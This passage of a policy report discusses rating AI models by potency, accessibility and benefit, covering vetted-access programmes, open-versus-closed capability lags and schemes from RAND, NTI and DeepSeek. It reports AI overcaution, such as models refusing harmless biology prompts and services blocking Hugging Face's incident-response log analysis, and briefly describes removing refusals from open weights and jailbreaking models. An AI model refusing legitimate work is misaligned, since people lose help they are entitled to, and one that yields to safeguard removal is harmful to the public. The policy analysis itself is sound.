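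Applicants give Anthropic details about themselves and their organisation, describe their security work and attest to the security controls that their chosen level requires. An earlier version of the rules also required users to let Anthropic retain their data. Customers with a zero-retention arrangement had to set up a separate workspace for this work. The programme at first covered only Opus and Sonnet. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announced that Anthropic was extending it to Mythos, a stronger model, for teams working on systems they have authority to protect.

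OpenAI's Daybreak programme has two levels, Blue and Red. According to OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*, most organisations should start with Blue, which covers defensive work on their own systems. Red needs separate approval and makes an organisation eligible for a specialist model, GPT-5.6 Cyber. *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (Shao, 2026) reports that a newer model, GPT-6 Cyber, went at first to only a small number of approved customers. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber*, the company also trained the model to stay within the limits that a researcher sets, which is a safeguard in addition to the vetting.

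Individuals who apply to Daybreak must be at least 18. OpenAI considers their identity, the risks, the intended use and whether they could strengthen cybersecurity more widely. It also checks that they have hardware security keys, small devices needed in addition to a password to sign in. This is a sensible requirement because people who can't pass the vetting have a reason to steal the accounts of those who did.

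Vetted-access programmes restrict access much more than an ordinary subscription does, but a scorer should not rely on the label "vetted". One approved organisation may have five people using the model or five thousand. A description of planned work is also easy to write, so the score should depend on how the developer checks it and whether anyone later compares it with the logs.

### Vouching for biologists

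Anthropic's verification programme for Mythos 5.2 covers biology as well as cybersecurity. Vetting matters even more in biology because filters work less well there. A filter can compare a protein design with known pathogens, but it may miss a dangerous design that is unlike anything known, and nobody can yet reliably predict from a protein's sequence whether it would be harmful.

Feldman, Feldman and Anton (2026), in *Know Your Scientist*, therefore propose borrowing from the rules against money laundering, under which banks verify their customers and watch for odd transactions. Their scheme has three layers:

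1. A scientist applies through a university, company or other research institution, which confirms who the scientist is and vouches for the project. The model's host decides which institutions to trust and rejects anyone on government exclusion lists, such as those for sanctions and terrorism.
2. The host screens the model's outputs for similarity to known pathogens and harmful functions. A person reviews a flagged result if the declared project doesn't explain it.
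3. The host watches each user's behaviour over time for patterns that don't fit the declared research.

A flu vaccine researcher, for example, would often trigger the second layer, because vaccine designs resemble parts of the virus. A reviewer would see that this fits the project and let the work continue. The reviewer would look more closely if the same output came from someone who had registered to study mitochondrial genomes.

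The main penalty is loss of access. An institution that kept vouching for people who misused a model could lose access for all its staff. Hosts would share a list of those they had removed, so that nobody removed from one service could move to another. Feldman and colleagues would ask for less proof for a small protein model than for one that can design a whole genome.

Institutions already know their own staff, so this would probably take honest scientists little time. It would be less effective against a trusted insider. The FBI concluded that a scientist at a US Army laboratory sent the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001, and the laboratory would readily have vouched for him. Only the second and third layers could catch such a person. The scheme also works only when users reach the model through a host. Several biology tools, including the protein-design model RFdiffusion,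 have public weights, and anyone who runs a private copy bypasses all three layers.

### Marginal risk and its baseline

A regulator also needs to know a release's marginal risk, which is how much the release adds to what people can already get. Marginal risk became a common test for open models after Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues published *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* in 2024. They objected to studies that showed a model giving dangerous information but didn't check whether a search engine would have given it too.

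People use the same reasoning against restrictions on guarded models. Uren (2026) argued in June, in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, that freely available models had closed the gap with the leading ones, so there was little point in debating who should have Mythos. This was premature, because the best open model that AISI had tested by July performed like closed models released before Mythos Preview, the first version of Mythos. The restriction also gave trusted defenders time to use Mythos Preview before attackers had a comparable model, and according to Fasano and colleagues, they found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software in that period.

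As with drug precursors, judging each model alone can hide a large combined effect. Suppose a regulator allows any release that raises an attacker's chance of success by no more than two percentage points over the best model already free to download. If ten developers in turn release free models that each add the full two points, the regulator will allow every release, but the attacker's chance will rise by 20 points in total.

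The remedy is to measure each release against both the models available that day and a fixed baseline, such as the open models of January 2026. The regulator can then limit the total rise in how easily the capability can be obtained, as well as the rise from each release. Developers will reasonably object that this punishes the tenth company to release a model for what the previous nine did, but the regulator can no longer prevent the earlier releases.

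The accessibility score should not include marginal risk. If it did, two identical models released a week apart would get different scores, and the second would look safer only because the first was already available. A classifier can record marginal risk separately and use it to judge what a restriction would achieve.

### How far open models trail closed ones

A guarded service gives protection, at most, until people can download an equally capable model. The lag between the two releases is therefore one of the most useful numbers in this step, but published estimates range from about two to ten months.

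*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) takes an open model's score on a general index and finds the first day when a publicly available closed model scored as high. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) compares scores on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index. AISI ran its own tests, including short tasks and long attacks on simulated networks.

| Estimate | Open model | What it measures | Lag |
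|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General ability | 93 days |
| Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Short cyber tasks | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Attacks on simulated networks | Just under 7 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best open models since January | General ability | 4 months on average |

The estimates differ partly because they were made at different times. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November and 93 days behind on 3 December, because the lag grows by a day each day until a better open model appears. Barry's estimate predates the release of those weights, so the newer model may explain part of the difference between three months and six or seven.

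The measured gap also depends on the test. AISI found a wider gap between open and closed models on long attacks than on short tasks, though it considers the long attacks weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. Open models don't always trail by more in cybersecurity than in overall ability. NIST found that GLM-5.2, an open model from June 2026, matched a closed model from December 2025 in overall ability and one from February 2026 in cybersecurity.

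Public benchmarks probably overstate the abilities of open models. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models lagged closed models by four to six months on public benchmarks and by eight to ten months on benchmarks with private questions. One likely reason is that developers can train on the public questions or very similar ones.

Finally, Raschka counts only closed models that the public can use, and notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. That works for comparing products, but a measure of how long a guarded service protects the public should start when the first vetted users get the model, which may be months before general release.

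For a model whose main danger is cyberattack, the cyber estimates apply, and they give a lag of four to seven months. AISI's earlier range was six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025, so the lag may be shrinking. AISI warns against applying its result to other abilities, so the same figure may not hold for biology.

### From a lag to an expiry date

A simple sum turns the lag into a date:

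expected expiry = date the guarded model first reached users + lag

Mythos Preview offers a way to check this. It reached its first users in April 2026, so a lag of four to seven months puts the expiry between August and November. On 29 September, Fasano and colleagues judged that an open model with similar cyber abilities, GLM-5.3, had arrived. Epoch AI's index gives a slightly later date. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report scores of 160 for GLM-5.3 and 165 for Mythos Preview in October, and caution that some scores come from only a few tests.

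The forecast was fairly accurate, but one success is weak evidence. AISI had said in July that it could not predict from its figures whether open models would repeat Mythos Preview's jump.

Mythos 5.2 came out in November 2026, so by the same calculation its protection would expire between March and June 2027. A regulator who sets the model's tier in December should count on only three months of protection and plan a review for March. If no open model has caught up by then, the regulator will only have done a review earlier than needed. Waiting until June could leave the tier out of date for three months. The protection could end sooner if somebody stole the weights.

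The developer still has reason to keep its checks after the expiry date. Some would-be attackers won't know how to run a downloaded model, and the developer may still catch those who try its service first by checking the logs. But after that date, stricter checks on the guarded model will do little to stop a capable attacker, who can use a downloaded model instead. The date is just as useful to defenders, because a hospital or a software company can estimate from it how long it has to fix the flaws that the guarded model can find.

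### An access scale from 0 to 4

The scale below measures how easily someone can obtain the full capability, unrestricted by safeguards. A classifier should score each domain separately, since a service may have strong safeguards for biology and weak ones for cybersecurity. Each score should reflect the easiest route a determined person could realistically take.

| Score | Who could obtain and use the full capability |
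|---|---|
| 0 | Only the developer's own authorised staff. |
| 1 | A limited set of users whom the developer has approved one by one. It logs their work and can cut them off. |
| 2 | Anyone who passes a routine identity check, or a member of the public with the rare skill and persistence to get past strong safeguards. The developer can still close accounts. |
| 3 | Many people with some money or technical skill. Simple techniques usually defeat the service's safeguards, or the weights are public but need costly hardware and expert help. |
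| 4 | Almost anyone, cheaply and without checks. The weights are public, and people can run them on ordinary computers or use a copy that someone else hosts. |

A model with public weights should never score below 3, however expensive it is to run. Hardware gets cheaper, people compress models, and one skilled person can host a copy for thousands of others.

For cyberattack, Mythos 5.2 would get a 1 if Anthropic checks applicants as its rules describe. Fable 5.2, which is the same model with stronger safeguards and is open to everyone, would get a 2. The tests by Fasano and colleagues suggest that simple techniques fail against Claude's safeguards, but they don't show how long the safeguards would hold against an expert with weeks to try. GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro would both get a 4. Few people own machines that could run either model, but those who don't only need to find someone who does.

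## Weighing beneficial use

Regulators of drugs and chemicals test for benefit in three ways. US drug law requires an accepted medical use before a drug can leave Schedule I. One criterion in the Chemical Weapons Convention is whether industry makes a chemical in large commercial quantities. The 1971 drug convention grades how useful a drug is in treatment.

General AI models pass all three tests. Doctors use them to draft notes, companies use them on a vast scale, and every leading model is very useful to somebody. A yes-or-no test would therefore give the same result for each model. Grading usefulness wouldn't help much either. Many of a model's skills are as useful to attackers as to defenders, so the most dangerous models would tend to get the highest marks for benefit.

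It is more useful to ask what benefits people would lose if the developer restricted access to the model instead of publishing its weights. The European Union reasons similarly about strong hydrogen peroxide, counting only its benefit over weaker solutions. Most of a model's benefit to its users does not count under this approach, because they would get the same help from a hosted service.

The answer also depends on which open models already exist. A developer who argues that a release adds little risk because similar models are free to download must accept that it adds little benefit for the same reason. Judging marginal benefit one model at a time can also mislead, just as it can with marginal risk. A regulator could end open access to ten similar models in turn, each time noting that the others remain, and end up destroying something valuable.

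### What open weights add

Tse and colleagues sort the benefits of open weights into four groups: outside scrutiny, research, wider adoption and the spread of power. They add that these benefits don't by themselves settle whether to release a particular model. Good measurements of the benefits are scarce. Özcan and colleagues found few studies of the economic effect and relied partly on an estimate that open-source software will add about 2.2 per cent to national economies in the long run. That estimate is only an analogy, because weights differ from software. Five narrower claims are easier to check.

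Research is the use that most clearly needs access to model weights. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett et al., 2026) identifies which scientific aims a closed model can serve.

| Aim of the research | Is a closed model enough? | Are open weights enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Show that some model can do a task | Yes | Yes |
| Generate solutions that someone can check | Yes | Yes |
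| Measure or compare models | Only in principle | Yes |
| Explain a model from its behaviour | Only in principle | Yes |
| Explain a model from its internal workings | No | Sometimes; may also need training data or code |

"Only in principle" covers problems that a provider could fix. Providers change their models, sometimes without notice. Scores on one test about prime numbers differed by up to 60 per cent between the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Hidden instructions and filters also make it hard to tell whether a result comes from the model or from the service around it. A provider could keep old versions running and offer researchers the bare model, but Michaelov and colleagues knew of no provider that guaranteed lasting access to old versions.

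Researchers need weights to study a model's internal workings, but perhaps not those of the strongest models. *Position* (2025) proposes making leading laboratories release small "analog" versions of their models, and cites evidence that safety methods developed on small models carry over to large ones. Researchers with access only to small models would still be unable to study abilities unique to the largest ones. A developer could let vetted researchers use the largest models' weights, an option that the US telecommunications agency NTIA raised in *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024).

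It is harder for a service to match the privacy of a model that users run themselves. A provider can promise to delete a hospital's data, but it then gives up the logs that help it catch misuse. A service is also no use to a clinic that lacks a reliable internet connection.

Open models do cost less to use, but people often exaggerate the difference. The trade site Forkast compared DeepSeek V4 Flash, which costs $0.14 per million tokens read and $0.28 per million written, with Claude Fable 5, which costs $10 and $50. Fable costs about 70 times as much for reading and nearly 180 times as much for writing, but it is also much stronger. On tasks that an open and a closed model both solved every time, AISI's figures still show the closed model costing about 45 times as much. Some of that gap comes from openness. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* explains that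 any company with servers can sell access to an open model, so competition pushes the price towards the cost of computing. The developer of a guarded model could cut its price too, but nobody else can undercut it with the same model.

*Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an industry letter dated 24 July, mainly argues for independence from a few suppliers. It warns that customers can get locked in to one provider and that relying on a handful of closed models would create single points of failure. The letter began with 25 signatories and had 235 by early August, according to *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026). Many signatories profit from open models, including Nvidia, which sells the processors that run them. But the worry about dependence is well founded, since providers do retire models that people rely on. Competition among guarded services reduces this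 dependence, but users need a copy of the weights to remove it entirely.

The best evidence on cyber defence comes from one incident at Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) recounts that staff needed to analyse logs after an intruder got into the company's systems. They first tried leading models through commercial services, but the services' safeguards blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. Staff then ran GLM-5.2 on their own machines and finished in hours what would usually take days. This also kept the attacker's data and the stolen credentials in-house.

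Vetted programmes such as Anthropic's and OpenAI's are meant to prevent this kind of refusal, but they help only organisations that get approval before an attack. They can also do a great deal of good. Defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities with Mythos Preview. Hugging Face needed a capable model it could run immediately, and GLM-5.2 was good enough, even though stronger closed models existed. This is a reason to keep good open models available, but a weaker reason to release the strongest models openly.

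### The dispute over the strongest weights

The Manhattan Institute, a New York think tank, published its proposal in October 2026. Leading American laboratories want Congress to give them a safe harbour from antitrust law so that they can cooperate against threats such as the theft of their models. Under the proposal, laboratories that used the safe harbour would in return have to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once each model had passed independent risk tests.

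The argument for this trade is that restricting American releases won't eliminate open models. American companies publish weights irregularly, so businesses that want to plan ahead build on Chinese models, which independent tests have found much easier to jailbreak. Regular American releases would give those businesses a safer choice. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) also warns that rules penalising open weights would hand leadership in open models to other countries.

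Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an antitrust exemption a ruse. If Congress agreed with them, the institute would have nothing to trade. The proposal also doesn't depend on opening the strongest models. Part of its criticism is that laboratories keep even their older models closed, so a company could release last year's model while keeping this year's closed. This would preserve most of the gains from openness.

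Other defenders of openness dispute the danger itself. The Wilson Center's *The Paramount Importance of Open Models for American AI* argues that the hard part of making a biological or chemical weapon is getting skill, materials and a laboratory, and that closed models offer much of the same text. A small trial for Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives some support to the first point. Twenty people without a scientific education had five hours to plan the reconstruction of the 1918 flu virus, using either Kimi K3 or Reflection's open model, Beam, and 17 of them scored zero. The trial is little evidence of what a trained biologist could do, and the Wilson Center's argument is much weaker for cyberattacks, where the model's output can be the weapon.

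Anthropic set out its position on open weights in July. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, opposes banning them and calls open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He wants mandatory safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. He thinks open weights may carry more risk than closed models because developers can't withdraw them and find it very hard to apply safeguards or monitor their use. He also worries that biology favours attackers, because a model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while developing and distributing a defence takes years.

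Anthropic sells closed models, and Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) points out that closed laboratories stand to gain from closer scrutiny of open ones. Critics including David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, say such scrutiny could amount to regulatory capture. That is a good reason to have someone independent run the tests, but it doesn't change the fact that a developer can't withdraw a dangerous model after publishing it. If the developer instead guards a model for six months and then publishes it, people lose six months of the extra benefit.

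The Manhattan Institute and Anthropic would both test capable models before release, so they disagree less than the slogans suggest. The harder disagreement is over what to do when the tests are inconclusive. *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, by Thinking Machines, the American developer of the open model Inkling, proposes choosing the most open option that the evidence supports at each stage, starting with steps such as monitored access and access for vetted defenders. This seems right for the strongest models, provided that somebody sets a date for the next decision, because a temporary restriction could otherwise easily become permanent.

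### Weighing benefit request by request

The developer of a guarded service can decide which questions the model answers and for whom, rather than making one decision for the whole model. For example, a verified scientist can get an answer that the public can't. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark for this kind of sorting. Fifteen specialists wrote its 542 prompts, which fall into three sets.

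| Set | Prompts | Content | Who should get an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe Avoidance | 249 | The narrow range of topics with the highest risk, such as how to obtain live dangerous pathogens | Nobody, apart from specially vetted people who test safeguards |
| Biomedical Dual-Use | 149 | Research methods that someone could misuse, such as general techniques for engineering viruses | Verified researchers with institutional oversight |
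| Related Biology | 144 | Harmless biology, including safe questions about risky subjects | Everyone |

Marshall and colleagues tested 52 models as a member of the public would use them, so a model should have refused the first two sets of prompts and answered the third, which was harmless. Refusal rates on the first two sets ranged from 5.6 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.1 to 96.4 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.6. But Sonnet 4.6 answered only 76.3 per cent of the harmless prompts, refusing about 34 of the 144. Most of these were close to dangerous topics. These refusals reduce the model's benefit to people such as students and doctors.

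Stricter safeguards don't have to reduce beneficial use much. Between May and July, Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusal rate rose from 45.5 to 73.5 per cent, largely because blocks outside the model began to stop requests, but its answers to harmless questions hardly changed. The middle set of questions is more difficult. Marshall and colleagues warn that researchers may share logins and that proof of identity doesn't reveal what someone intends.

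Developers can't enforce different policies for the three sets once users can download a model's weights. The model runs on the user's own computer, where nobody checks who is asking, and anyone can claim to be a virologist. The developer therefore has to choose one policy on the middle set for everyone, and both options are bad because refusing denies help to real virologists and answering gives it to everyone else too. Users can also modify the model to remove its refusals. Marshall and colleagues recommend removing the most dangerous material from the training data, which is more durable but can't make the middle set available to only some users.

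Developers can train open models to refuse more often. In November, Reflection reported refusal rates of 77.1 per cent for Muse Glimmer and 64.6 per cent for Beam. The best open model in the July paper, GPT-OSS-120B, scored 47.1 per cent. Part of the apparent progress comes from differences between the tests, because GPT-OSS-120B scored 61.3 per cent in Reflection's version, which used different models as graders. Both tests used models whose refusals had not been removed.

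A service's strict safeguards also provide less security when permissive open models are available. DeepSeek-V3.1 alone usually answered 379 of the 398 prompts that it should have refused, although the benchmark doesn't measure whether the answers were correct. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* concludes that strong safeguards on closed models offer little practical security if highly capable, permissive open models are freely available.

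### A benefit scale from 0 to 2

The scale below measures the benefit people would lose if the developer guarded the model. A model needs separate potency and accessibility scores for each kind of harm, but only one benefit score, because publishing the weights releases all of its abilities together.

| Score | What people would lose if the developer guarded the model |
|---|---|
| 0 | Very little. A guarded service, or the open models already available, would meet almost every lawful need. |
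| 1 | Something definite. Identifiable users would lose research, privacy, savings or independence, but most could manage with a weaker open model or a special arrangement. |
| 2 | Something important. Many people, or an essential service, need to run this model themselves and have no adequate substitute. |

Anyone who claims a 1 or a 2 should name the users, the task and the substitute that fell short. Hugging Face named all three in its account of its break-in. If nobody has had a chance to gather such evidence, a provisional 1 is fairer than a 0. A 0 would repeat the mistake in US drug law of treating an unstudied drug like a useless one. The provisional score should have an end date, so that a developer can't keep it by never gathering the evidence.

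A new general chatbot much like several that are already free would get a 0. A small model that works offline in a language other models handle badly could get a 2, if clinics relied on it. Mythos 5.2 would get a 1. The public can use Fable and vetted defenders can use Mythos, but outside researchers can't examine the weights and nobody can run the model privately. GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro would also get a 1, judged at the time of their release. Each gave people a stronger model to run themselves, but older open models already met most of the need. Because all three models would get the same score, their tiers will depend on potency and accessibility.

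## Four AI schemes that already use capability and access

Four published schemes sort AI systems by some mix of what they can do and who can get them. The Global Risk Index and a framework from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) cover specialist biology tools, which predict or design things such as proteins and genomes. DeepSeek's policy covers its own models, and Toh and Jain's scheme covers all kinds of AI. The schemes differ mainly in whether access is a factor in the rating or is granted based on it.

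### The Global Risk Index

RAND Europe, a research institute, and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, published the Global Risk Index for AI-Enabled Biological Tools in September 2025 to identify the tools that most need closer study.

*Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (Zakaria, 2026) identified 1,131 tools: 890 from the scientific literature, 196 from expert suggestions and 45 from targeted searches. It shortlisted 367 that might have leading capabilities and chose 57 of those for full assessment. They fall into eight categories, such as protein engineering, genome design and predicting the properties of pathogens.

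The team scored each of the 57 tools for misuse-relevant capability, meaning how far the tool could help someone make a more harmful toxin or pathogen. It also scored them for maturity and availability, meaning how finished the tool is and how easily people can get it. These measures are close to potency and accessibility. The team then combined the two scores to place each tool in one of three bands.

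| Band | Response | Tools | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | Action recommended | 13 | 23% |
| Amber | Consider action, case by case | 15 | 26% |
| The rest | No immediate action | 29 | 51% |

Zakaria's slides don't give the weights of the composite's two halves. Whatever the weights, the composite has the same weakness as the DEA's measure of abuse potential, because both mix danger with access. Anyone who uses the index therefore needs both scores.

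The team picked the 57 tools because they looked advanced, so the 23 per cent share rated Red may not hold for biology tools in general. The 13 Red tools are about 1 per cent of all 1,131, but nobody fully assessed the other 1,074.

More than 60 per cent of the 13 Red tools, or at least eight, are open source. If wider availability raises a tool's score, as the design implies, open tools will reach the Red band more often than equally capable closed ones. The high share of open tools may therefore reflect the scoring rather than unusual carelessness among the developers of the most dangerous tools. To find out whether dangerous tools are unusually open, someone would have to compare tools with the same capability score.

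The figure shows that restricting access would now achieve little for most of the Red tools, since nobody can recall the copies. Zakaria's recommendations fit that situation. They include urgent, deeper testing of the priority tools, investment in safeguards and oversight, and regular reassessment.

A Red rating carries no legal force. *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard* (Manlangit, Sorensen and colleagues, 2026) reviews 18 American and British laws, policies and guidelines that might apply to protein engineering, the category where the index calls for the most urgent action. It finds no enforceable duty that begins when an AI tool produces a design. Existing controls start later, for example when someone orders the DNA to make it. The paper came out of a hackathon and had no independent legal review, so its reading of the law is useful but not settled.

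Manlangit and colleagues also note that the index doesn't name the tools it assessed, and they think this was deliberate. A public list of the 13 most worrying tools would save an attacker a lot of searching. But without one, outsiders can't dispute a rating and users can't look up a tool before installing it. The Chemical Weapons Convention lists its chemicals because factories have to know what to declare. Any scheme that imposes duties has to publish its list for the same reason, though an index that only advises governments can keep its list private.

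Beneficial use doesn't count towards the bands, though Zakaria lists cost–benefit analysis as an improvement for future assessments. Zakaria also warns that a tool becomes riskier when someone connects it to a general AI model that can plan experiments and explain the results. Scoring the tool by itself would miss this added risk.

### From a list to an observatory

The index went out of date quickly. Most of the 57 finalists were less than 18 months old when the team did its research, so if development has continued at that pace, many of the strongest tools of late 2026 are probably missing from it.

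RAND is therefore building a successor, described in *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools*. The platform would eventually search the web for new tools automatically. A language model would screen them first by reading their technical descriptions, and experts would review the ones that looked important. The public would see summaries, and trusted governments would get the detailed assessments.

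A language model that reads descriptions can only judge what developers write about their tools. If a developer plays down a dangerous ability or doesn't notice it, the first screening could miss the tool. RAND could measure how often this happens by having experts assess a random sample of the tools the model passed over.

The observatory will also include a calculator where developers enter a tool's characteristics and release plans to get a risk estimate and suggested safeguards. It handles access more usefully than the original index does, because a developer could compare publishing the weights with hosting the tool before doing either. RAND says the result won't be a safety certificate. That is wise, because developers supply their own answers and could adjust them until the estimate looked acceptable.

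### NTI's grid of tools and users

NTI, an American non-profit that works to reduce nuclear and biological threats, sets out its scheme in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026). The paper recommends the capability half of the Global Risk Index as a starting point for rating tools and adapts its list of misuse scenarios. It leaves out the half that scores availability, so access appears only in the result of the rating.

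A developer first considers how far the tool could help with any of the scenarios, such as designing a more harmful toxin. Three features can push the rating up:

- The developer trained or validated the tool with new experimental data that nobody else has.
- It can produce working designs unlike anything in nature.
- It works across many kinds of organism.

The resulting risk level determines who may have the tool, and the answer depends on the form in which they would get it.

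| Risk level | Example | Who may have the full model | Who may use it through a service |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | Predicts whether a protein will interact with other molecules | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2, low | A general model of proteins or genomes that nobody has validated in a laboratory | Identifiable, legitimate users | Anyone |
| 3, medium | Designs versions of a common gene-therapy virus that escape existing immunity | Legitimate users with a reason to need it | Identifiable, legitimate users |
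| 4, high | Learned from the genomes of high-risk pathogens, with new laboratory data on their variants | Legitimate users with a specific project | Legitimate users with a reason to need it |

The last two columns use the same series of checks, but above level 1, using a tool through a service requires checks one step less strict than downloading it. For example, using a level 4 tool through a service requires the same checks as downloading a level 3 tool. In effect, Carter and Butchello treat a service's oversight as lowering the risk by one level.

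The one-level reduction is a judgement and won't suit every service. A service that screens each request and reviews unusual patterns of use might deserve more than one level, while one that keeps logs but never reads them deserves less. A regulator could keep the grid but base the size of the reduction on tests of the service.

Some developers already work in a similar way. Google DeepMind's release of AlphaFold 3, its model for predicting protein structures, fits the pattern in the grid's second row. Anyone can use a version of the model through a service, and people with an academic or other non-commercial affiliation can download the weights.

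### What the checks involve

Users show that they are identifiable and legitimate by giving an email address or phone number that a computer can check, and evidence that they belong to an institution or a relevant group. To show a reason for access, they also prove their identity on a call or with an official document, and show that they take part in science, for example through publications. For a specific project, the developer checks grant documents or institutional approval, or speaks to one of the user's colleagues who knows the plans.

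Carter and Butchello took this approach from companies that make DNA to order, which have stricter requirements for customers whose sequences resemble a pathogen's. For risky orders, they often require more than NTI would at level 4 and may ask a biosafety officer to sign. The difference makes sense because the companies ship physical material, while a biology model supplies only information.

The riskiest cells in the grid let people have a full copy of a level 3 or level 4 tool. A licence would forbid them to pass it on, but a single leak can't be undone. Suppose each recipient has a one in 1,000 chance of ever leaking the file, on purpose or by accident. The chance of at least one leak is about 5 per cent with 50 recipients and about 63 per cent with 1,000. The number of copies therefore matters as much as the quality of the vetting, but the grid doesn't limit how many can be issued.

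Carter and Butchello mention a safer option, in which approved users work with the weights on protected computers that block downloads. This should be the default for level 4 tools, with exceptions for projects that can't work that way.

The developer, or a platform that hosts the tool, decides the risk level and who passes the checks. Small academic groups would struggle to keep this up as staff leave and grants run out, so Carter and Butchello recommend shared platforms and want funders to pay for hosting. They also worry that requiring proof of legitimacy favours rich, established universities over newer institutions, particularly in poorer countries. One interviewee wanted a human to judge applications so that an automatic check wouldn't reject honest scientists with unusual backgrounds.

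The scheme has no score for benefit, but benefit affects its design. Keeping the weights private might help a biologist in a small hospital, because a hosted tool is easier to use than a download.

The grid doesn't account for existing access, so it would put checks on a level 4 tool even if copies were already public. Most Red tools in the Global Risk Index are already open source, so the framework can do less about them than about unreleased tools. The evidence for it comes only from case studies, interviews and a workshop, so nobody knows how many dishonest applicants the checks would stop.

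### DeepSeek's three tiers

On 3 December 2026 DeepSeek posted a 12-page summary of its policy on serious risks from its models. It covers the same four domains as the potency scale, from cyberattack to loss of control. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) reports that the company rates a model separately in each domain instead of using an overall score. DeepSeek bases the rating on a comparison with other companies' models.

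| Tier | The model's ability in the domain | What DeepSeek requires before it publishes the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | The usual safety assessment |
| L2 | At or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading closed models | Also a red-line analysis, strict measures to reduce the risk and approval by an ethics committee |
| L3 | At or above the leading closed models | Also a documented safety margin between the remaining risk and the red line |

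DeepSeek took its red lines, the levels of risk it says a release must not reach, from a framework by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. A model that reaches L3 in even one domain falls under the strictest rule. V4 Pro could not have been L3, since Concordia AI found it below the leading models in every area it tested.

In the evaluation described by 程 (2026) in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*, evaluators ask first what the model can do, then whether it tends to do it, and finally whether the safeguards available in a particular channel reduce the risk enough. The last answer can differ between the hosted service and the download, so DeepSeek approves the two separately. It tests every candidate for open release with the service's guardrails removed.

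The second question mainly matters for harm a model does by itself. 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, explains that DeepSeek distinguishes a model that can deceive people from one that is also inclined to. This distinction is fair for a hosted model but gives much less reassurance for published weights, because a user can train the inclination into a copy.

If the remaining risk is unacceptable, DeepSeek can pause the release, switch to another version of the model or remove the dangerous ability, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026). Moonshot tried removing the dangerous ability from Kimi K3.1 Pro and lowered its hacking score by less than ten percentage points, so DeepSeek would need to retest the altered model before relying on removal.

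DeepSeek's ethics committee, which has at least seven members, approves the open release of any L2 or L3 model. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* lists the members' teams as management, security, legal, policy, model, product and operations. The committee may invite outside experts. DeepSeek keeps its safety evaluators separate from the teams that manage releases, which offers some protection, but the committee can still consist entirely of employees, some of whose teams benefit from a release.

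The model card that DeepSeek publishes with each model would summarise the test results and give the reasons for the release. But ChinaTechNews points out that the company relies on expert judgement instead of numerical limits and doesn't promise to publish its full analysis of the safety margin. If DeepSeek published the weights of an L3 model, outsiders couldn't check how wide the margin was.

The policy may not be in force. *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026), from the Chinese news site 观察者网 (Guancha), reports that the document had gone from DeepSeek's website by 4 December. The article shows the company's transparency page on both days, relies on copies saved by other people for the details, and gives no reason for the removal. ChinaTechNews published its account of the policy the next day without mentioning the removal.

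The removal doesn't prove that DeepSeek changed its mind, because companies also take documents down to correct mistakes. But without an official text, outsiders have little to hold the company to. The tiers are still worth studying as a design, because other developers of open models face the same choice.

### How a model can drop two tiers without changing

DeepSeek compares each candidate with a reference model, the strongest open-weight model at the time, so the line between L1 and L2 moves. An L1 release can't move it, because an L1 model is by definition weaker than the reference. But if DeepSeek publishes an L2 or L3 model that beats the reference, or a rival publishes a stronger model, that model becomes the new reference. Nobody can withdraw published weights, so the reference can rise but never fall.

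The line between L2 and L3 also moves, because closed models keep improving. Some invented cyberattack scores show the combined effect on an unreleased model whose own score stays at 70.

| What has happened | Strongest open model | Leading closed model | Tier of the model that scores 70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 50 | 70 | L3 |
| A closed developer releases a stronger model | 50 | 85 | L2 |
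| A rival publishes the weights of a strong model | 75 | 85 | L1 |

The model can do as much harm in the last row as in the first. DeepSeek could publish it at first only with a documented safety margin, but by the last row it needs only the usual assessment, even if the rival did no safety testing. Since open models have recently trailed closed ones by four to seven months in cybersecurity, an ability that counts as L3 today could count as L1 by the middle of 2027.

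The steps between references can be large. On Moonshot's hacking test, Kimi K3 solved 33 per cent of tasks and Kimi K3.1 Pro solved 81 per cent. If those had been the references before and after 4 November, a model that solved 60 per cent would have dropped from L2 to L1 that day.

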